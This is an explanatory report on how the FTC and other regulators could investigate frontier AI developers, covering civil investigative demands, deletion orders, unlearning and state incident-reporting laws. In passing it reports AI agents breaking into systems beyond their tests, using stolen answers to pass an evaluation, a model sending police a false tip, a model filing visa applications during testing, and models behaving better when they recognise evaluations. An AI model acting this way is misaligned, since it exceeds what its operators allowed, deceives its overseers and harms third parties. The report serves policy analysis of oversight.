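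- **The tools.** A model with a web browser, a code editor and several hours can do far more than one that must answer at once.
- **The model's awareness of the test.** Some models recognise evaluations and behave better in them. The reverse can also happen, as when Anthropic's models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation.

To interpret a test result, an investigator needs to know the number of attempts, the instructions, the tools and why testers stopped. Without these details, a system card's statement that a model "did not complete" a task is nearly useless. The company's records should contain all of them, so a CID can obtain them without any new test, and they might be enough to prove that a published claim had no reasonable basis.

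FTC staff who tested a model independently for one week would probably miss abilities that the company's engineers had found, because the engineers may have worked with it for months and know how to get the best from it. The developer could then advertise that the government had found nothing. The best use of a short test would be to repeat a few of the company's own experiments with more attempts and fewer safeguards.

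### Who at the FTC could read all this?

The FTC does not appear to publish a current count of its technologists. Its April 2026 budget request divides all its staff between consumer protection and competition, and lists the Office of Technology only as one of several supporting offices. The agency as a whole had the equivalent of 1,292 full-time staff in fiscal year 2024 and 1,225 in 2025, according to the FTC. Congress approved 1,100 for 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC submits budget request for FY 2027*, which is about 15% fewer than in 2024.

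For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the FTC asked for 1,183 staff, including 583 for consumer protection. The consumer protection staff already have a lot of work. In fiscal 2025 the agency filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court and checked whether about 1,700 defendants were obeying earlier orders. The FTC wrote the request more than three months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the AI cases it describes are about false marketing. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that he needed more money because lawsuits were expensive and he wanted to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. He has since begun hiring technical staff for the current investigation, but the number is unclear.

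The shortage matters more for some records than for others. FTC lawyers can read messages and minutes as well as anyone. The agency's data security specialists should be able to follow an AI agent's break-in, since the commands would look much like a human hacker's. Evaluations are harder because someone has to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and there is no reason to expect the FTC to employ a virologist.

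Ferguson could borrow or hire experts to read these records. The budget request would let the FTC hire temporary experts and consultants under a federal law. Before an outside virologist could read material obtained through a civil investigative demand, they would have to count as authorised staff or the company would have to consent. The FTC may share that material with other law enforcement agencies, but the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models for the government, is not a law enforcement agency. A developer might still consent to the centre's involvement if it already works with the centre and would rather have its results read by people who understand them.

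The FTC will also need help with the logs, because nobody can read those of 1,000 agents line by line. The obvious tool is a language model, but two of the leading suppliers are the companies under investigation. FTC staff could use a competitor's model or one they run themselves. Either way, they would have to check a sample by hand, because the model might miss an unusual session that matters.

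## What does an order to delete a model achieve, and what does it reveal?

If FTC staff review the logs and conclude that a developer broke the law, the agency has to choose a remedy. The most drastic one it has used against companies that build AI is algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete models or algorithms because of how a company built or used them.

Disgorgement ordinarily means giving up the proceeds of a wrong. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) gives the example of an embezzler who buys property with $100,000 of an employer's money. If the property is worth $150,000 by the time anyone finds out, the employer may be able to claim all of it. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with it (Mintz, *Algorithmic Disgorgement*).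 Deleting only the data after training takes little away from the company, because the model has already absorbed whatever was useful.

An order to delete a model also makes up for the FTC's limited power to obtain money from companies. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that it could not recover consumers' money through its usual route to court. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel (2022), lawyers who advise companies on AI, point out that the FTC can still obtain other kinds of order, and that a complex model may have taken years and millions of dollars to develop.

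### What companies have had to delete

The FTC first used the remedy in November 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The firm had gathered data on more than 50 million people through a Facebook app whose users were told it would not collect identifiable information. The FTC's *Final Order* required the firm to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" derived even partly from it, and to provide a sworn list of everyone who had received the data. The order had little practical effect, because the firm had already gone out of business and did not oppose it. In related settlements, the FTC required the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, and the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it.

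Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, was still in business when it settled with the FTC in 2021. It had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users the feature was on by default, with no way to turn it off until 2019, and the company used some of their photos to develop its own face recognition technology. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to destroy any model "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. The wording sets no minimum, so read literally, it covers a model developed with millions of photos even if only one came from an Ever user.

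The FTC used similar wording in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-management app for children as young as eight. The companies had collected children's information without parental consent. They paid $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department, which handled the case in court. The FTC let them keep data if parents later agreed, but they had to destroy any models built with the illegally collected data.

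Ring, Amazon's home security camera business, settled with the FTC in May 2023. According to the FTC, hundreds of Ring's employees and contractors could watch customers' private videos, including footage from bedrooms and nurseries. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) made Ring delete models it had developed by having staff review and label recordings from before March 2018. The requirement covered only models that Ring could reasonably identify, and Ring could keep a model if deletion was "technically infeasible", provided that its chief executive named the model and explained the problem under oath.

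Amazon's own settlement over its Alexa voice assistant, filed on the same day as Ring's, did not require the company to destroy any models. The government accused Amazon of keeping children's data too long and failing to delete it when parents asked. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) stops Amazon from using deleted data to create or improve models, but it expressly lets the company keep using models it made before the deletion.

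In December 2023 the FTC announced a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. FTC (2023), the agency's complaint, alleges that staff followed customers around or banned them from stores because of alerts from the system. The system once matched a Black woman to a photo that Rite Aid had labelled as "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photos and any models derived from them, and it had to tell other companies that had received the photos to do the same.

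None of these orders concerned a frontier model. Lee counts at least nine FTC settlements with deletion clauses after Cambridge Analytica, up to early 2025. Because the companies agreed to the terms, no judge had to decide whether the FTC can force deletion on a company that fights it. Slaughter thought the authority comes from the FTC's power to order relief reasonably tailored to a violation. Some commentators doubted this, and in 2022 the agency considered writing the remedy into a rule.

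Other enforcers have had mixed results. In 2022 Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy face recognition models trained on Texans' photos, but it later settled without that requirement. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted which users would run short of money. Alipay had built it with data on about 40 million people who had not properly consented.

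### Tainted data and harmful use

Lee distinguishes two kinds of order that tend to be lumped together as "disgorgement." A data-based order targets a model because its developer trained it on tainted data, regardless of what the model does. It follows the same principle that keeps illegally seized evidence out of a criminal trial. A use-based order targets a model because it is hurting people, even if the developer built it lawfully, and is closer to a product recall.

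The FTC's deletion orders have been based on data, though Rite Aid's is a borderline case. The FTC objected to how Rite Aid used face recognition and did not allege that it had collected the photos illegally. But the order required the company to destroy any model derived from those photos, which may not have included the model that produced the false alerts.

Demands to delete a model because of how it is used come mostly from elsewhere. A mother who blames a chatbot for her son's suicide has sued its maker, Character Technologies, and asked for deletion on both grounds. The EU's AI Act lets authorities require that AI systems be withdrawn or recalled, which some commentators read as a power to order a model's destruction.

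Lee thinks both kinds often miss their target, because many companies contribute to a single AI system. The problem is more obvious with the use-based kind. Rite Aid bought its technology from two vendors. If the FTC had destroyed the vendors' models, other customers who used them carefully would have lost them too. Rite Aid could have bought a replacement and made the same mistakes, which according to the FTC included using poor photos, leaving staff untrained and not testing accuracy. Lee therefore wants regulators to match the remedy to the harm and consider its effects on everyone who depends on the model.

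This criticism applies well to the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Deleting Anthropic's models would not have corrected the configuration error that left its test machines online, and it would have stopped anyone from repeating the sessions to see how often the models misbehaved. The order against Everalbum let the company keep material that a government agency asked for, and an order against a frontier developer would need the same exception.

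Deletion makes more sense if the danger lies in the model itself, for example if a thief could strip out its safeguards and use it to plan an attack. But the developer would still have the data, code and staff to build another, so an order that required only deletion would delay the danger only for as long as retraining takes.

### Why a model cannot simply forget

A company can easily delete a customer's record from a database because the record has a location. Data cannot be deleted from a trained model in the same way. During training, a developer repeatedly shows the model a small batch of data, measures its errors and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce them. One private message may change billions of weights by tiny amounts, and every later adjustment builds on the result. No section of the finished file contains the message, so an engineer cannot cut it out. Gesser and colleagues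 conclude that removing unlawful data may be "extremely difficult", which makes destroying the model a logical remedy for a regulator.

The only sure way to remove data's influence from a model is to retrain it without that data. Retraining costs about as much as the original training and, for a frontier model, could easily take longer than the 90 days Everalbum and Ring had to comply.

The cheaper method is approximate unlearning, in which engineers train the existing model a little further so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. They can then test whether it still reproduces the messages, or assigns them noticeably higher probability than similar messages from outside its training data. A model that passes these tests may still retain traces of the data. In experiments on language models, a little more training has often brought back material that unlearning seemed to have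 removed.

The cost of complying with a deletion order depends heavily on when the developer used the unlawful data. Developers usually train a language model on a vast general dataset, then refine it on much smaller ones. If the unlawful data appeared only in the second stage, the developer can return to a checkpoint saved before then and redo the refinement for a fraction of the cost of training from scratch.

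Gesser and colleagues note that an order to delete one model may also lead to the deletion of a chain of others, because many models take their inputs from other models. Frontier developers often train new models partly on the answers of older ones, and the words "in whole or in part" seem to cover the newer models too. If a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot retrieve the copies.

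### A small share of a very expensive model

The developer and all the figures in this example are hypothetical. The developer spent $400 million training a model on 15 trillion words, of which 30 billion (0.2%) came from the private messages of 3 million people who used its chat app. It had promised never to train on these messages. It has since spent $600 million on a second model, trained partly on the first model's answers.

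| Remedy | Cost to the developer | Influence of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored messages only | Almost nothing | Unchanged |
| Approximate unlearning, with outside tests | $5 million | Smaller, but nobody can prove that it has gone |
| Delete the first model and retrain it | $400 million and several months | Gone from the first model |
| Delete and retrain both models | $1 billion and several months | Gone from both |

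Retraining the first model would cost $400 million, or about $133 for each person whose messages the developer took. If the developer instead paid only for the messages' 0.2% share of the data, it would owe $800,000, or 27 cents a person.

The developer would argue that the lawful 99.8% of the data produced nearly all of the model's abilities. This argument is strong because disgorgement depends on tracing the gain to the wrongdoing. Lee draws a comparison with the rule on illegally seized evidence, which lets prosecutors use evidence that the police would have found anyway. Similarly, the developer would have built almost the same model without the messages.

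The FTC would reply that the developer chose to mix the data and should bear the consequences if nobody can now separate it. The law of restitution often resolves that kind of uncertainty against the wrongdoer. The agency could add that a payment of 27 cents a person would not deter any developer from taking the messages.

A court would probably refuse to order full deletion on these facts. Judges usually give the FTC wide discretion over remedies, but they expect a remedy to be reasonably related to the violation. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction would also consider the hospitals and businesses that relied on the model and had done nothing wrong. The most likely result is an order to delete the stored messages, attempt unlearning under outside supervision and keep the messages out of future models.

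Different facts would strengthen the FTC's case for deletion. If the model recited people's messages to strangers, the injury would continue for as long as the model was in use. If executives had known about the promise and ignored it, a judge would have less sympathy for the cost. And if the messages had been used only in the second stage of training, so that going back to a checkpoint cost $10 million, deleting the affected version would look reasonable.

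The FTC does not have to win this argument in a settlement, where, as Gesser and colleagues note, it can often obtain terms that a court might not order. A small company may accept deletion to avoid a lawsuit, but a developer with a billion dollars at stake would have a strong reason to go to court.

### What companies have to report

Deletion orders also generate information. Everalbum's has fairly typical requirements:

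- a sworn statement within 90 days that it had deleted the models, with details of anything it had to keep for legal reasons;
- a sworn report after one year on how it was obeying each part of the order;
- a notice within 14 days of any relevant change in the company's structure;
- ten years of records, each kept for five years, including complaints and public claims about privacy;
- further reports and documents within ten days whenever FTC staff ask for them.

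The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the government sues the company for breaking it. Staff can also pose as customers and interview employees who agree to talk.

To comply with a deletion order, a company has to work out which data went into which model, and that inventory may be the most useful thing the order produces. Gesser and colleagues advise companies to keep one in advance, so that if a regulator objects to one set of data, they can prove that their other models never used it. A developer that follows this advice will have a history of every important model, which an investigator could request through a civil investigative demand (CID).

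Compliance reports go to the FTC's enforcement lawyers, who have many other companies to watch, and the public sees little of them. One exception is the 2022 report by Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, which the FTC published with redactions. It contains one sentence about the deletion, in which Paravision says it submitted its sworn statements on time, and far more about the company's ethical principles. Paravision does not name or count the models, or explain how staff found them. It also describes its current training data only in general terms, as public datasets, photos of consenting employees, and images from suppliers who must obtain consent.

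Paravision swore in its compliance report that it had destroyed the algorithms. Mintz treats the report as evidence that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but it is better evidence of what the company swore than of the destruction itself. The order may not have prompted the deletion, since Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* notes that the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms when the FTC finalised the settlement. The loss also does not seem to have seriously harmed the business. Paravision told the FTC that it had not trained the technology it was selling on Ever users' photos, and that this technology ranked among the best in the world in tests of face recognition vendors.

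The FTC's order requires Ring to run a privacy and security programme for 20 years and hire independent assessors to examine it at the start and every two years after that. Ring must test its networks every four months, and its products before each launch or major change. It must also report unauthorised access to customers' videos.

The FTC would learn more about a frontier developer from these terms than from a deletion certificate. The agency has no general power to make companies test products before release, but Ring agreed to such testing in a settlement. A similar order could require a developer to test the isolation of its systems before each new training run and report every escape. Assessments would need to be more frequent, because a developer might release several models between two of them. The company would also be hiring its own examiner, so the FTC would want to see the examiner's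 working papers as well as the conclusions.

### The FTC's position in 2026

The FTC now seems reluctant to order deletion. On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He said all options were still available, but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Lee also argues that a remedy should fit the harm, though Meador's main concern was that the FTC should not tell companies how to run their businesses. The agency had also left deletion out of a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data. Even the Rytr order, which the FTC later set aside, banned a service without requiring the company to delete a model.

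On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The facts resembled those of the earlier deletion cases. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, the chief executive of Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, asked OkCupid for photos in 2014. The site handed over nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data, without a contract or any limits on use. OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out such sharing, and the companies denied it for years.

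The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), as filed with the court, does not require anyone to delete a photo or a model. It bars the two companies from misrepresenting how they handle users' data and sets reporting duties much like Everalbum's, with a sworn report after one year and a 20-year term. It does not require a privacy programme or outside assessments. It does not bind Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing. It also lacks a clause like the one in Rite Aid's order, which would have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete what it had received.

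Clarifai says it deleted the material anyway. The company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), which draws on Reuters. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties. The FTC may have asked for the deletion privately, since Clarifai certified it to the agency, but the public can't tell from the order.

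By then the photos were more than eleven years old, and Clarifai may have long since replaced the models. The company did not say how long it had used them. Trahan called the deletion "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. The order does not cover Clarifai, so it does not require the company to explain which models it deleted or whether it had used them to build others.

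## Where do these powers fall short of oversight of catastrophic risk?

The FTC settled with OkCupid more than eleven years after the site gave away its users' photos. A delay that long is bad in a privacy case, and it would defeat the purpose of oversight if the danger were a model that could help someone make a weapon. Even so, lawyers who study how to govern advanced AI have taken the agency's powers seriously.

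### The case for using them

In July 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, published a memorandum on how far the US government could oversee frontier models without new legislation. It measured existing powers against a demanding standard, a system for tracking and licensing AI chips, the training of models and their release. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the institute concluded that existing powers could not add up to such a system. But it ranked the FTC's consumer protection authority among the five most promising, after the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers and conditions on federal funding. It gave four main reasons:

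- The FTC can act against a practice that is only likely to injure consumers.
- It can pursue a developer whose product criminals foreseeably misuse, on the theory that the developer supplied them with the means to deceive.
- It has a template in its data security cases. It argued that careless security was unfair, and most of the companies settled, agreeing to take precautions and accept outside audits. Similar settlements with one AI developer after another could come to resemble a licensing system.
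- It can use Section 6(b) studies to collect confidential information without accusing anyone, which could help the government keep track of new models.

The institute thought these powers could work as a stop-gap but not as a permanent substitute for licensing. It saw little sign that the FTC wanted responsibility for AI safety, and it cited commentators who thought the ban on unfair practices would be an "awkward tool" against threats such as weapons development. It also worried that the FTC had become so politically divisive that its involvement might polarise the subject.

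Some of this is out of date. The FTC retreated from the theory about supplying the means to deceive when it set aside the Rytr order. But it has now opened an investigation into safety incidents and is using civil investigative demands (CIDs), which the institute did not discuss in its section on the FTC.

The Commerce Department had already used the power that the institute ranked first, the Defense Production Act, to start collecting safety test results from developers on a continuing basis. It did so in January 2024 under an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked a year later. The FTC's powers do not provide for continuing collection. The agency has to ask for such results company by company, and it needs a reason connected with consumers.

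### Acting late, and without warning

The FTC demanded documents twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That delay is tolerable if an agent has stolen passwords, but if a model had helped someone release a pathogen, the outbreak would be over or out of control before the first document arrived.

But the FTC can investigate before a disaster happens. *Morton Salt* allows it to do so on suspicion, or just to make sure that a company is obeying the law, and a small break-in can be a good reason to ask about a larger danger. Investigators in 2026 are looking at incidents that did limited damage but came from weaknesses that could cause much more.

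The agency's deeper problem is learning that there is something to investigate. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, notes that developers often disclosed agents' break-ins weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Even the developer may not know at first. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed about two months later, in late September, and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An investigator who relies on complaints and news reports will usually find out later than the developer does.

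Consumer protection law also doesn't require developers to report incidents or test models before release. A developer that runs no dangerous-capability evaluations has no bad results to hand over. The FTC can partly make up for this. It requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims, which gives those that advertise safety a reason to test, and it can require testing through consent orders, as it did with Ring. But these tools work only on companies that have made claims or already faced enforcement.

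A legal duty to report is less of an improvement than it sounds, at least as legislators have written it so far. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all make frontier developers report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

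- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in physically hurt no one, so only the last kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the agents arguably deceived OpenAI, since they used stolen answers to pass its test, but the agents may simply have used every means available. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and was not trying to provoke a real attack. The requirement of higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the actual damage was far from mass injury. GovAI's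 *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials have said the incident did not meet the state's threshold.

The FTC could therefore use a much older law to demand records of an incident that California's specialised law did not cover. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report would not have revealed much, since the state laws require little more than a date and a short description. They list what remained unknown about the break-in, including how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. They conclude that officials need investigative powers to get such details. The FTC could request all four in a CID.

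### Harm to people who are not customers

A pandemic would plainly injure consumers, even though someone who steals a model's weights to build a weapon threatens people as citizens, whether or not they have ever paid for a chatbot. The bigger obstacle to an unfairness case is that *LabMD* left unsettled whether a small chance of an enormous injury is enough.

A deception case requires no injury. If a developer told customers that its weights were safe from theft when its own security team had reported the opposite, the FTC could sue before any theft occurred. But two developers with equally weak security could face very different legal risks because one had made more claims about its security in its marketing.

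SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were written to address catastrophic risk, partly share the same problem, because three of their four kinds of reportable incident require harm that has already happened. However, the laws also require frameworks and risk summaries from large developers, even if their models have never hurt anyone.

### Findings that stay inside the agency

Suppose FTC staff discover that a developer's test machines were online because of a fault in widely used software. Every other developer, and whoever maintains the software, would need to know, but the FTC may share confidential findings only with law enforcers and Congress. A complaint might explain the fault publicly years later.

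The specialised laws are not much more open. New York, like California, exempts reports of incidents and internal risks from public records requests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires an annual public report on incidents starting in January 2028, but the incidents will be anonymised and aggregated. According to the version of California's law on Counsel Stack, state officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That is a wider group than the FTC can share with, but it still excludes the company's competitors and independent researchers.

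Some secrecy is sensible, because a full description of a successful break-in would help others repeat it. In urgent cases, the FTC could publish general advice that names no company and reveals no trade secret, much as it already publishes security advice for businesses. Advice to check that test machines cannot reach the internet would have been useful to several developers in 2026.

Such advice cannot provide outside criticism of the evidence. Arnold and Llerena found that experts outside government, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, had done much to explain the Hugging Face break-in using only public facts. Those experts could not examine anything OpenAI gave the FTC.

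### Stopping a release

Developers do not need the FTC's permission to release a model, so the agency can stop a release only by persuading the company or a judge.

The FTC's civil investigative demands cover only past and present conduct, but under section 53(b) of title 15, the agency can ask a federal court for an injunction against someone who "is about to" break the law. It regularly obtains emergency orders against suspected frauds within days. In principle, it could do the same the week before a launch if it had evidence that the developer was about to sell a model with false safety claims.

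The FTC would face practical obstacles in blocking a launch. It would need evidence beforehand, but the launch date may be the first thing it learns about the model. A judge would have to weigh predicted harm against the losses to customers waiting for the product. The developer could also defeat a case based on deception by deleting the false claim and releasing the same model.

No American state law considered here lets officials veto a model on safety grounds either. New York can penalise a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The clearest 2026 example of a government halting access to a frontier model came from export controls, which the institute had ranked second. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used them on 12 June to force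 Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. An agency that can do this in a day has a much stronger emergency tool than the FTC, though it has fewer of the safeguards a court provides.

### What staff write down

A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company noticed, what engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor needs this same information to prove what a company knew. Once staff learn that the FTC is collecting their messages, some will raise concerns by phone instead of in writing.

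The FTC investigates to decide whether to sue, so it can't easily ask what went wrong without also deciding who should pay. Aviation has ways to separate the two. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Federal law also keeps the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, out of lawsuits for damages. For AI, GovAI, a research organisation, recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements that would encourage developers to report early and candidly.

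The Trump administration has, if anything, joined the two roles more closely. As a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, Ferguson tells developers to report incidents immediately. He also runs the agency that can sue them over what they report, so their lawyers will read every draft report with the risk of a lawsuit in mind.

Still, the loss of records would probably be limited. Computers automatically log what a model does, and a developer that switched off those logs would struggle to find out why its own systems were failing or to show a reasonable basis for its safety claims. In October 2026 three federal agencies, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices that include tamper-resistant logs and an analysis of each incident's root cause. The records most likely to disappear are opinions, such as the engineer's message that a test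 was too easy. Investigators would lose more evidence of what the company knew than of what the model did, which would hurt a deception case more than efforts to understand the danger.

### Who runs the agency

Congress designed the FTC to have five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these grounds, writing that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Slaughter, who had argued for algorithmic disgorgement, sued to challenge her removal.

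On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three, holding that the limit on removing commissioners was unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same limit after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner. A president can now dismiss a commissioner for opening an investigation into a favoured company, or for declining to open one into a critic.

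The available evidence doesn't show that this explains the current investigation, and Anthropic's suggestion of selective treatment is unproven. But the White House has already influenced the FTC's AI work. The agency set aside the Rytr order after the White House told it to review old orders. A developer on good terms with the president has less to fear from the FTC than the text of Section 5 implies.

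The public also loses information when the FTC has no minority-party commissioners. Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case, written while he was in the minority, is one of the best public accounts of what the FTC had failed to prove. Outsiders learned a little from his Snap dissent about a complaint they could not read. If the agency now dropped a strong case against a developer, there would be no commissioner from the other party to object. In September 2025, the Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office while it considered the case. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reports that Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that presidents could extinguish agencies' "bipartisanship and independence".

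Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling on grounds of accountability. He wrote that officials can remain accountable to the president, "and the President to the people", only if they answer to him (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). This argument has some force for catastrophic risk. A president who took the danger seriously could now have the FTC act without waiting for a predecessor's appointees to leave, and voters would know whom to blame for inaction.

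Under the ruling, the president could probably also dismiss the leaders of a new federal AI regulator if Congress gave it power to investigate and sue. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as a different kind of body. But an AI regulator would be much more like the FTC than a central bank. State attorneys general are therefore more valuable than before. Most of them answer to their own voters, and those suing OpenAI come from both parties.

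### Rules written for the purpose

The state laws impose ongoing duties on developers. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, so a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law. Its risk assessments go to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It creates a dedicated office inside the state's financial regulator and requires developers to pay for it. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

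Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Arnold and Llerena criticise some of the state laws for restricting what officials can share about developers' internal use of models, and warn against leaving such information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

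The European Union's powers are the strongest on paper. Articles 91 to 93 of its AI Act let the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and evaluators can ask for access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission can therefore run new tests, while it is very doubtful whether the FTC can. Since 2 August 2026, a developer that refuses access or ignores a request has faced a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

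Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI notes that the rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons. On 4 December, the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report. It may face a challenge to its authority because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this covers the break-ins, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The FTC has no such exemption, so it may find unreleased models easier to investigate in this respect.

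Federal arrangements in the United States rest mostly on cooperation. On 1 June 2026 Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Lawfare, the administration has created a licensing system in practice. Outsiders can't easily judge this because, The Information reported, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

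The newest requirement is incident notification. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing. This prompted the Super Intelligence Force to say on 9 October that immediate disclosure was "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, found that the statement did not explain how officials would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

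The voluntary practices from NIST and its partners do at least define the right event, a "control incident," in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident. The agencies also ask about near misses, which the state laws leave out.

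| Channel | What information it yields | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Almost any existing record, including raw logs and messages, plus sworn answers | After an investigation opens | FTC staff; other law enforcers and Congress on conditions; the public if a case follows |
| California, SB 53 | Frameworks; summaries of risk assessments; short incident reports | Frameworks in advance; summaries at release and, for internal use, usually every three months; incidents within 15 days | The public for frameworks and release reports; state officials for the rest |
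| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, plus statements of who owns the developer | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | The public for frameworks and release reports; a state office for incidents and internal use |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Incident reports; independent audits | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | State officials and auditors |
| EU AI Act | Documents, answers and access to the model for new tests; incident reports | On request; incidents without undue delay | The European Commission and experts it appoints |
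| US order of June 2026 | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release | The federal government |
| US notification demand of October 2026 | Accounts of incidents, in whatever detail the developer chooses | "Immediately", with no stated penalty | The White House task force and those affected |

Officials learn through the specialised American channels, on a set timetable, that something exists or has happened. The FTC's demand is slower and has a narrower legal purpose, but it is the only American entry in the table designed to make an unwilling company hand over the underlying messages and logs.

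### How the two kinds of law can work together

A developer that says little is hard to sue for deception. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework and summaries of their test results. False statements in those documents could be deceptive under Section 5 as well as illegal under the state laws.

The FTC has a good argument that it can act against a developer for false statements in a framework the law required it to publish, even if the developer objects that it wrote the framework for legislators and made no promise to customers. California has required commercial websites to post privacy policies since 2004, and the agency has kept bringing cases against companies that break them.

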